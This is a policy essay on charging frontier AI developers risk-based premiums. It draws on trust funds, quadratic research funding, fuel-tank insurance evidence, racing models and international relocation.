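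| Net payment | $1 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |

The safety work costs $1 billion and saves only $0.5 billion, so the developer won't do it. Any grant above 80% of the premium has this effect. Even a 50% grant would lead the developer to stop after $2 billion of safety work, when $3 billion would be best.

The government could require developers to spend their grants on safety research. That would help only if the grants paid for research the developers wouldn't otherwise have done. A grant that replaces money from a developer's own research budget is equivalent to unrestricted cash.

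Equal grants preserve most of the incentive. Suppose the government divides 90% of the $100 billion equally among the ten developers, so each receives $9 billion. If one developer does the safety work, its premium falls by $5 billion but its grant falls by only $450 million, because all ten share the reduction, so it saves $4.55 billion. With only two developers, it would save $2.75 billion.

However, equal grants would also reward companies for building frontier models. For example, the project described earlier earns its developer $4 billion before safety costs and the premium, and benefits nobody else. It loses $2 billion at the full premium, so the developer should not build it. If all ten developers did the safety work, each would receive a $4.5 billion grant, and the project would become profitable. Giving the money to universities and independent laboratories would avoid this.

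### Paying victims

Where a disaster leaves victims to compensate, a fund built from premiums might still hold far too little to pay them.

Suppose an AI disaster would cost $100 billion and has a 1% chance of happening each year. The premium is $1 billion a year, so the fund would take 100 years to collect the full cost, ignoring interest. After ten years it would hold $10 billion, and the chance that the disaster had already happened would be almost 10%. For the $10 trillion catastrophe, with a 0.1% annual risk and a $10 billion premium, filling the fund would take 1,000 years. A car insurer avoids this problem because it collects from millions of drivers who rarely crash at the same time.

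A government can cover the gap by borrowing. For example, Superfund, an American fund that cleans up contaminated land, can borrow from the general budget if it repays the money with interest by the end of 2032 (Congressional Research Service, *The Hazardous Substance Superfund Trust Fund*, 2025).

A large balance may also help victims less than it seems to. According to the White House (2026) budget for fiscal year 2027, Superfund held about $11.5 billion in federal securities in September 2025. These are debts that one part of the government owes another. To redeem them, the Treasury has to tax, borrow or cut other programmes, as it would without a fund. Victims therefore depend more on a legal promise to pay than on the size of the fund.

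### What existing funds charge for

Three American funds collect taxes in advance for harms that the company responsible might not pay for. None of these taxes falls when a company takes more care.

| Fund | Tax | Balance |
|---|---|---|
| Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund | 9 cents per barrel of oil, until the end of 2025 | $9.6 billion in September 2024 |
| Vaccine Injury Compensation Trust Fund | 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents | $4.7 billion in November 2025 |
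| Superfund | 18 cents per barrel of oil in 2026, and $0.44 to $9.74 per ton of listed chemicals | $11.4 billion in September 2025, including money from settlements |

The oil fund can spend at most $1.5 billion on one spill, a limit that Congress set so that a single disaster could not empty the fund. The Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025) compares this with the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, for which BP and other companies paid about $67 billion. If they had been unable to pay, the fund's current limit would have covered about 2% of that.

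The oil tax does little to prevent spills, because it is 9 cents a barrel whether the tanker is well run or leaking. It also doesn't cover crude oil from oil sands, which the tax authorities have treated as exempt since 2011, although the fund can pay to clean up that oil. A premium charged only on models above a compute threshold could have the same gap if the government also compensated victims of smaller models.

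Congress has repeatedly let the oil tax expire. It lapsed from 1995 to 2006, again in 2019, and, according to the IRS's *Section 4611 Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Financing Rate Expiration* (2026), again at the end of 2025. One argument against renewing it was that the fund already had enough money, since it had recently earned more in interest than it spent. That is a good reason to end a tax meant only to fill a fund, but not a Pigouvian tax, because a full fund does not reduce the risk of spilling the next barrel.

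The vaccine fund once came closer to charging for risk. Until 1997, according to the U.S. Code's *Internal Revenue Code* (2010), a dose of vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis carried a tax of $4.56, while one without the pertussis component carried 6 cents. The Pink Sheet's *Vaccine excise tax flat rate proposed by HHS would reduce industry payments*, a 1995 trade report, called this scale "risk-based". But the rates varied only by type of vaccine, so two manufacturers of the same type owed the same tax per dose however carefully they worked.

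In 1995 the Clinton administration proposed a flat rate of 51 cents per component, which it expected to save $46.8 million on one year's federal vaccine purchases. Congress adopted the 75-cent rate two years later. This halved the tax on the three-disease vaccine to $2.25 and raised the tax on the version without pertussis 25-fold to $1.50.

A flat rate does less harm in the vaccine programme than it would for AI, because the programme isn't trying to discourage vaccination. *Overview and Updates of the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP)* (Rizek, 2025) lists the programme's aims as compensating injured people without requiring them to prove fault, keeping vaccines available and stabilising their cost.

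Superfund's taxes apply equally to careful and careless chemical companies. The Congressional Research Service notes that critics object that a company owes the taxes whether or not it has released anything hazardous. A polluter can also pay twice, since it owes the tax and remains liable for cleaning up its own sites. Of the two, only the liability gives it a reason to be careful.

### Matching developers' research spending

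Safety research is a public good when every developer can use the results, whoever paid for them. Suppose a $1 billion project would lower each of ten developers' premiums by $300 million. Together they would save $3 billion, but no developer would pay for the project alone.

Trout points out that the premium makes this problem easier to solve because the research lowers developers' bills. Only the developers would then have to cooperate to fund it, instead of countless potential victims.

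To help them, Trout would use quadratic funding, a method taken from the work of Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl. Developers and research institutions propose projects, each developer contributes to the ones it wants, and the government adds enough to bring a project's total to

total funding = (√c<sub>1</sub> + √c<sub>2</sub> + … + √c<sub>n</sub>)²,

where c<sub>1</sub> is the first developer's contribution, c<sub>2</sub> the second's, and so on.

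| Contributions | Total from developers | Government adds | Project receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of $100 million | $100 million | $0 | $100 million |
| One of $90 million and one of $10 million | $100 million | $60 million | $160 million |
| Ten of $10 million | $100 million | $900 million | $1 billion |

The government adds the most when many developers contribute, because this suggests that the research would help many of them. In the last row, a developer that withdrew its $10 million would cost the project $190 million, so each has a strong reason to contribute.

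The formula also leads developers to fund the right amount of research. If a project's total is F, an extra dollar from a developer that has given c adds √(F/c) dollars to the total. With ten equal contributions, that is $10. Each developer receives only a tenth of the benefit, but each dollar it gives adds $10 of research, so it contributes as if it were paying the full cost and receiving the full benefit. With unequal contributions, developers still stop contributing when the last dollar of research saves them a combined $1.

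This result assumes that developers decide separately and that the government knows who they are. A single company could secretly divide $100 million among ten apparent donors and raise its project's funding from $100 million to $1 billion. Ten real developers could also agree to propose one project each and give $10 million to all ten projects. Each developer would then spend $100 million and receive $1 billion for its own project. The government would pay $9 billion, even if the projects were useless to everyone except the companies that proposed them.

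Trout acknowledges that quadratic funding needs more testing and defences against collusion and fraud. False donors should be fairly easy to detect when there are only a few developers. Collusion may be harder to detect, because developers could have honest reasons for agreeing to fund each other's projects. The government could also use the heavy fines for collusion and rewards for whistleblowers that Trout proposes for the risk survey.

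Trout also expects the projects to need little vetting, since developers can already tell from the premium which risks to reduce. That depends on how well the premium measures risk. If a reassuring study lowered experts' estimates without making any system safer, developers would save as much by funding it as by funding work that lowered the estimates equally by improving safety. They would also have little reason to fund research that mainly helped foreign companies or future competitors.

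### How much research to buy

Jones ends by asking whether the government should tax AI chips and spend the revenue on safety research. In Jones's model, some spending is worthwhile if, roughly,

ξ × T × WTP > 1.

Here ξ is the share of the removable risk that spending a year's national output would eliminate, T is the number of years of spending, and WTP is the value of removing that risk, measured in years of output. The baseline gives ½ × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If spending were a fifth as effective, the product would be 0.6, and the best amount to spend would be zero.

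But this test counts only one of the ten years of costs, which is the apparent error noted earlier. Counting all ten years removes T from the test, and the baseline then fails it. Under the model's full formula, research would then have to be about two and a half times as effective as Jones assumes.

Even very effective research is worth funding only up to a point. In the earlier example, each $1 billion of safety work halves the remaining risk, and only the first $3 billion is worth spending. If the government spent the whole $10 billion premium this way, the last $7 billion would prevent only about $1.2 billion of harm. Better methods can also lower the optimal budget, because researchers finish the most valuable work sooner. When Jones raises ξ from 0.5 to 0.8, optimal annual spending falls from 15.8% of GDP to 12.5%.

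The field might not be able to use the money quickly either. If each researcher cost $1 million a year, including computing, $100 billion would pay for 100,000 researchers, and the field would first have to find and train most of them. Laboratories can buy computing faster than they can hire, but they still need people to choose experiments and check the results.

### General revenue and earmarking

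The government could instead add the premiums to its general budget. It could spend the money wherever it did the most good, or cut taxes that discourage work and investment. If each dollar of income tax costs the economy an extra 25 cents, replacing $10 billion of it with premium revenue would save the economy $2.5 billion. The gain could be smaller, because the premium would raise the price of AI services and so reduce what wages can buy.

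Earmarking reserves revenue for a stated purpose, but it may not increase spending on it. Suppose Congress would have spent $3 billion on safety research anyway. If it earmarks $2 billion of premiums for research, it can cut its other research funding by $2 billion, leaving the total at $3 billion. Earmarking $10 billion would raise spending, but perhaps well beyond the useful amount.

Superfund is an example of earmarked money replacing general funding. General revenue has paid for much of Superfund's long-term cleanup work since the original taxes expired in 1995, but the White House proposes to pay for all of it from the current oil and chemical taxes in 2027.

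The usual argument for earmarking is that it protects a long-term programme from legislators who would rather spend the money on something more popular. Taxpayers may also accept a charge more readily if they know its purpose. But the Nuclear Waste Fund shows that a government can collect money for a project and then fail to carry it out.

Owners of American nuclear plants paid into the Nuclear Waste Fund so that the government would dispose of their used fuel. The Department of Energy reports a balance of $51.4 billion for fiscal year 2025, when it spent only $11.7 million from the fund. Its *Nuclear Waste Disposal* budget request for 2027 is for about $12 million, mainly to manage the fund and look after Yucca Mountain, the site once chosen for the waste. Commercial reactors have produced about 97,000 metric tons of used fuel, and most of it is still at the reactor sites.

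The owners sued the government for failing to collect the waste. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Waste Fund* explains that the Treasury pays their damages from a separate account for court judgments, and that these payments had reached $5.3 billion by the end of fiscal year 2015. The Heritage Foundation's *America Can’t Duck and Cover From Washington’s Nuclear Waste Disposal Failure* cites an audit that puts taxpayers' liability at $44.5 billion. Heritage is a conservative advocacy group, but the audit was for the department's inspector general.

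The government's failure eventually ended the fee too. Cawley (2015) told a House committee that a court had found no legal justification for collecting the fee while the department had no identifiable plan for the waste. In May 2014 the department stopped collecting it, giving up about $750 million a year, although reactors kept producing waste.

An AI premium could end the same way if the law justified it as funding for research and the research programme stalled. Developers could then challenge the charge even though their models were just as dangerous. Congress could make such a challenge less likely to succeed by basing the premium on expected harm and deciding separately how to spend the revenue.

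### Depending on the revenue

A government that relies on premiums may become reluctant to lose them. If all ten developers did the example's optimal $3 billion of safety work, total premiums would fall from $100 billion to $12.5 billion. If the government banned their systems, it would collect nothing. Finance officials would have a reason to oppose a ban, and an agency funded by the premiums would have a reason to keep its risk estimates high.

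Politicians sometimes give up such revenue, as Congress did when it let the oil and Superfund taxes lapse for years. But those taxes are small (Superfund's raised $1.56 billion in fiscal year 2025), and a government would find it much harder to give up $100 billion.

Safety researchers could have a similar conflict of interest. Trout wants independent experts to provide most of the risk estimates, but also wants premiums to fund research that many of those experts might do. Suppose a tenth of the revenue goes to research. If the experts raised their estimate of each developer's risk from 0.1% to 0.12%, premiums would rise by $20 billion and research funding by $2 billion. Researchers would also lose funding if the government banned the systems they study, so they might exaggerate the danger but still oppose a ban.

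The government could give safety research a fixed budget for several years, regardless of how much the premiums raise. Researchers would then gain nothing from a higher risk estimate, and their funding would not collapse if their work made AI safer. This is better than excluding grant recipients from the survey, which would lose many of the people who know most about the risk.

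## Would such charges change what developers do?

The case for a premium assumes that a developer will spend $1 billion on safety work to save $5 billion. No government has tested this on AI developers. The closest evidence comes from American states that made gas stations and small oil companies pay for risks that had fallen largely on other people.

### Leaking fuel tanks

Underground steel fuel tanks corrode and eventually leak, and a bad leak can cost more to clean up than the gas station will ever earn. Federal rules issued in 1988 required tank owners to have at least $1 million of coverage for each leak. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up state funds to provide it. Such funds typically charged $100 a year for each tank, whatever its condition, and got most of their money from a fuel tax.

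By the mid-1990s the Michigan and Illinois funds were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund going, while Michigan closed its fund to new claims and made owners buy private insurance from July 1995. In *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011) compared what happened next in the two states.

Private insurers charged much more for dangerous tanks. One insurer's 2004 prices ranged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old, and a past leak added 10–20%. An owner who replaced three 25-year-old tanks saved about $3,300 on premiums in the first year, more than the roughly $2,700 cost of doing the work a year early. Under a state fund, the owner would have saved nothing on coverage.

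| State | Cover after mid-1995 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Private, risk-priced | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois | State fund, flat fee | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana | State fund, flat fee | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell in all three states, partly because federal standards forced owners to upgrade or close old tanks. But Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 more leaks per 100 sites than Illinois's. Yin and colleagues calculate that this difference amounted to more than 3,000 leaks avoided over eight years, saving about $400 million in clean-up costs.

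That estimate may be too high, because Michigan began with older tanks and more leaks and so had more room to improve. If its rate had fallen by the same 46% as Illinois's, it would have reached 3.50 per 100 sites. The extra fall would then be 0.94, or about 2,000 leaks over the eight years, which is still a large effect.

About half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois came from stations that stayed open, where owners removed more tanks and especially old ones. The rest came from stations that eventually closed. Michigan didn't close a larger share of its stations than Illinois, but the ones it closed had leaked more often.

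Yin and colleagues think it unlikely that owners hid leaks to keep their premiums down, because Michigan and Illinois inspected 30–40% of sites each year, owners had to test the ground when they removed a tank, and failing to report a leak could cost $11,000 a day. Influences other than price are harder to rule out, since private insurers also refused to cover some old tanks and encouraged owners to use particular maintenance firms. Michigan is also only one state, so Yin and colleagues wanted researchers to repeat the study in nine others that later closed their funds.

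### Texas oil producers

Michigan's tank owners had cover both before and after 1995, so we can learn little from them about firms that have none. There is better evidence from Texas, where a 2001 law made oil and gas producers buy private cover for environmental damage that they couldn't pay for themselves. According to the American Economic Association, insurers based each company's premium on its finances and safety record.

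Boomhower (2019) found in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* that small producers then did much less environmental damage and produced less oil and gas. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records. Some expensive production stopped, and its costs to society may have exceeded its benefits. Shavell's model of judgment-proof firms predicts the greater care and the lower production.

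Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, draw a similar conclusion about fuel tanks. Bankruptcy weakens the threat of fines after a leak, but insurance can still lead small firms to take the right amount of care.

The Texas cover did not pay for all the damage. The Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift* quotes a campaigner who expected taxpayers to pay for plugging wells that bankrupt companies had abandoned. Compulsory cover can apparently improve companies' behaviour even when it is too small to pay for everything they leave behind.

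### Why this is weak evidence about a catastrophe

Insurers could price the risk of fuel tank leaks because Michigan alone had well over 1,000 leaks a year in the early 1990s, and the records showed that old steel tanks leaked most. An official pricing the risk of an AI catastrophe has no such records.

It would also be very hard to find out whether the premium had worked. Suppose five developers each run a 0.1% risk of catastrophe every year. Over 14 years, the length of the fuel-tank study, the chance of no catastrophe would be 93%. If a premium halved each developer's risk, it would be 97%. Fourteen years without a catastrophe would therefore provide almost no evidence about the premium's effect.

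The cheapest way to lower a tank's premium was also a good way to prevent leaks, because engineers already knew that double-walled tanks hardly ever corrode through. AI developers would also respond to a premium, but they might game whatever the government measured instead of reducing the risk. The two studies are therefore good evidence that firms respond to the price of risk, but much weaker evidence that pricing AI risk would reduce it.

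### Insurers as regulators

The insurers in Michigan did some of a regulator's work. Trout explains in the December 2025 article on regulation by insurance that insurance reduces harm overall only if the insurer's risk-based prices, inspections and safety conditions outweigh the moral hazard, which grows with the amount of cover.

Trout finds that insurance can do the most to change firms' behavior when they would otherwise take too little care. They may do so because they lack the assets to pay damages, expect a government bailout, are overconfident, or face competitors that cut corners. Insurance makes less difference for faulty products, because customers already punish the seller. An AI catastrophe would mostly hurt people who weren't the developer's customers, so Trout expects that insurance could be useful there.

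Ordinary insurers usually exclude such catastrophes, so Trout would prefer a single specialised mutual to provide the compulsory cover. A developer could not meet the requirement through a captive, an insurer that it owns and that covers no one else.

Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, propose a mutual that would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents, and pool research. They argue that lawsuits are a poor substitute because most end in settlements drafted by lawyers rather than in expert investigations of what went wrong. Trout and Dattani work at the same AI insurance company, which could benefit from rules that made developers buy more insurance.

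The members of a mutual pay for one another's accidents, so each has a reason to watch the others. But that reason is too weak for the largest disasters. Suppose five developers with $50 billion each would all be ruined if one of them caused the $10 trillion catastrophe. Safety work that halved one member's 0.1% risk would save the group $125 million on average, five times what it would save that member alone. The work costs $1 billion, so even a mutual that acted perfectly in its members' interests wouldn't require it. If the mutual provided $2 billion of cover, the work would reduce its expected payout by only $1 million.

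The law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff are more sceptical of the whole approach, and draw on lessons from cybersecurity in their paper *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025). In earlier research with Daniel Woods, they found that the lawyers who manage a company's response to a cyberattack often discourage investigators from writing reports, because a report could help someone sue. The lack of reports deprives insurers of the information they need to learn which precautions work.

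Trout also acknowledges, as critics have documented, that some insurers charged too little to win customers and some helped clients avoid liability by ticking boxes or hiding information. A single mutual would have no competitors to undercut, but its members would own it and would all prefer low premiums and easy standards.

### Paying for permission

A charge can also make people feel entitled to do what it was supposed to discourage. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, six of which introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. Late collections at those six roughly doubled, and they stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Perhaps parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and then came to see the extra time as a service they could buy.

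Ten day-care centres in one city can't show how common this effect is, and a larger fine might have worked. The effect would matter most if the premium were small or flat. Suppose a developer's staff would insist on the $1 billion of safety work because they felt responsible for the danger. If a flat premium convinced them that the company had already paid for the risk, the work might stop. A risk-priced premium could weaken their sense of responsibility too, but the company would still save $5 billion by doing the work. The premium could do lasting damage if the government later abolished it and the sense of responsibility did not return.

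Governments can also come to treat cover as an obligation. Yin and colleagues quote an official at the Environmental Protection Agency who had heard that states often paid for leaks even when owners had broken the technical rules. Owners and legislators had come to see the money as an entitlement, and refusing to pay would have left the leaked fuel in the ground. A government that sold an indemnity to AI developers would face the same pressure after a disaster, because refusing to pay for a careless developer would harm the victims.

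### Paying and racing on

The premium would still give developers a reason to reduce risk even if they raised their prices to cover it. Customers would buy less of a dangerous service, and a developer that halved its $10 billion premium would save $5 billion, which it could keep or use to undercut its rivals. The incentive would disappear only if the developer couldn't keep the saving, for example because a government customer had agreed to reimburse whatever premium it paid. Faivre and Cen warn that AI companies may lobby for a weakened tax that protects established firms and shifts the cost to users and smaller businesses.

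Racing is a more serious problem. Suppose two developers are competing for a $40 billion prize, and each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one does the $1 billion of safety work, the delay reduces its chance to 35%, which costs it $6 billion on average. Including that loss, the work would cost $7 billion and save only $5 billion on its premium, so it doesn't do the work. Its rival makes the same calculation, so each pays a $10 billion premium, although each would have been $4 billion better off if both had done the work.

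The premium fails here even though it is accurate, because it prices the danger to the public but not the harm that racing developers do to each other. A loading of more than 40% on the premium would make both developers do the work. Alternatively, the government could require both to do it, so that neither fell behind as a result.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses a model of three competing developers to estimate how much each part of the problem matters. In the model, a catastrophe would ruin all three, but each considers only part of the risk its own speed creates.

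| What the developers do | Share of computing power spent on making AI more capable | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 50% | 75% |
| Count the full danger to all three | 3.1% | 33% |
| Race for a prize that doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 12% |
| Follow the common rule that is best for all three | 0.06% | 6% |

The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and is not an estimate of the real risk. If racing carries a 25% risk instead, making developers count the full danger lowers the risk to about 8%, while the common rule lowers it to 4%. A premium resembles the case in the table's second row, but it would also cover harm to everyone outside the industry, so it could slow developers considerably more.

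*Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that a company that paused alone could lose its place at the frontier without making the world any safer. This may be too pessimistic about safety. In Gan's model, when one of the three developers slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals slow somewhat too, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. But that is only about a quarter of the improvement from binding all three, so a premium that covered just one developer would reduce the risk much less than one that covered them all.

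The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes work by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, who also find that more competitors make a race riskier. In their model, companies may keep racing even when they expect the technology to do more harm than good. A catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part, so they might as well try to win. A premium changes this calculation because a company can stop owing it by leaving the race.

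In the same model, taxing developers' resources can backfire when there are few developers, since they may have less to spend on safety. A flat premium could have this effect, but a risk-priced one would at least reward safety work.

### When risk moves abroad

A charge in one country reduces the harm expected from developers that pay it, but may increase the harm expected from those that don't. World risk falls if

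harm removed at home > extra harm abroad.

Suppose an American system carries $10 billion of expected harm. If its developer gives up the project, a less careful foreign developer might build a replacement with $20 billion of expected harm.

| American developer's response | Chance of a foreign replacement | Harm removed at home | Extra harm abroad | Change in world harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continues and does the safety work | 0% | $5 billion | $0 | −$5 billion |
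| Gives up | 20% | $10 billion | $4 billion | −$6 billion |
| Gives up | 50% | $10 billion | $10 billion | $0 |
| Gives up | 80% | $10 billion | $16 billion | +$6 billion |

If the charge stops the American project, world risk falls only if the chance of a foreign project replacing it is below 50%, the American system's expected harm divided by the foreign system's. If the American developer had already done the safety work, stopping it would remove only $5 billion of expected harm, and the limit would fall to 25%. Stopping a careful developer is therefore more likely to increase world risk than stopping a careless one.

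The same calculation applies to domestic companies that the law leaves out. Production in Texas moved to companies with better records, but AI work that left the premium scheme could go to companies with worse records. Faivre and Cen note that a narrow legal definition of AI would invite avoidance, while a broad one could tax activities unrelated to the harm.

The table assumes that foreign developers learn nothing from American ones. If they copy American methods, slowing American developers slows them too. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a country that is six months behind the leader and initially gets 81% of its progress by learning from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower needs a year to catch up. In the model, a one-year pause by the leader alone lowers the chance of a global catastrophe from 80% to 29%, and a pause by both countries lowers it to 27%.

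Some rules in Gan's model make the leading country safer but the world more dangerous. For example, a monthly limit on risk slows the leader mainly near the end, when AI is most capable. The follower, whose system has had less safety research, can then catch up. A premium that rose with capability might also slow the leader most at that stage, although Gan doesn't model a premium.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that the danger ends everywhere once one country finishes developing the most capable systems. If both countries pause for two years, the risk is 7% under that assumption, but 79% if the danger from each country continues until it completes its own development.

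A government could make relocation less attractive by charging every developer that sells in its market, wherever the developer trains its models. A company that moved abroad would still owe the premium unless it also stopped selling in that market. The charge wouldn't apply to a foreign developer that sold only in other countries or kept its most dangerous models for its own use.

People disagree about how much a domestic charge would affect international competition. An article in Lawfare denies that regulating American AI amounts to unilateral disarmament, but accepts that heavy-handed rules can slow a fast-moving field and protect established companies. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety rules affect the race too little to matter. That may be true of testing and reporting rules, but a premium could cost much more. Even if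 the developer in the $10 trillion example did the optimal amount of safety work, it would pay $4.25 billion for the work and the premium together.

If rival countries charged similar premiums, developers would have less reason to move abroad, but each government would be tempted to undercharge its own companies. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how governments that see AI as an arms race already postpone or weaken restrictions.

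Gan's model of an agreement to pause shows how long such cooperation might last. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats can get ahead faster, and the other has less time to respond. In the main example, both countries have reason to keep the agreement for 18.9 months, or 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much. An agreement on premiums could be harder to monitor than a pause, because each country would have to check the other's risk estimates as well as what its developers were building.
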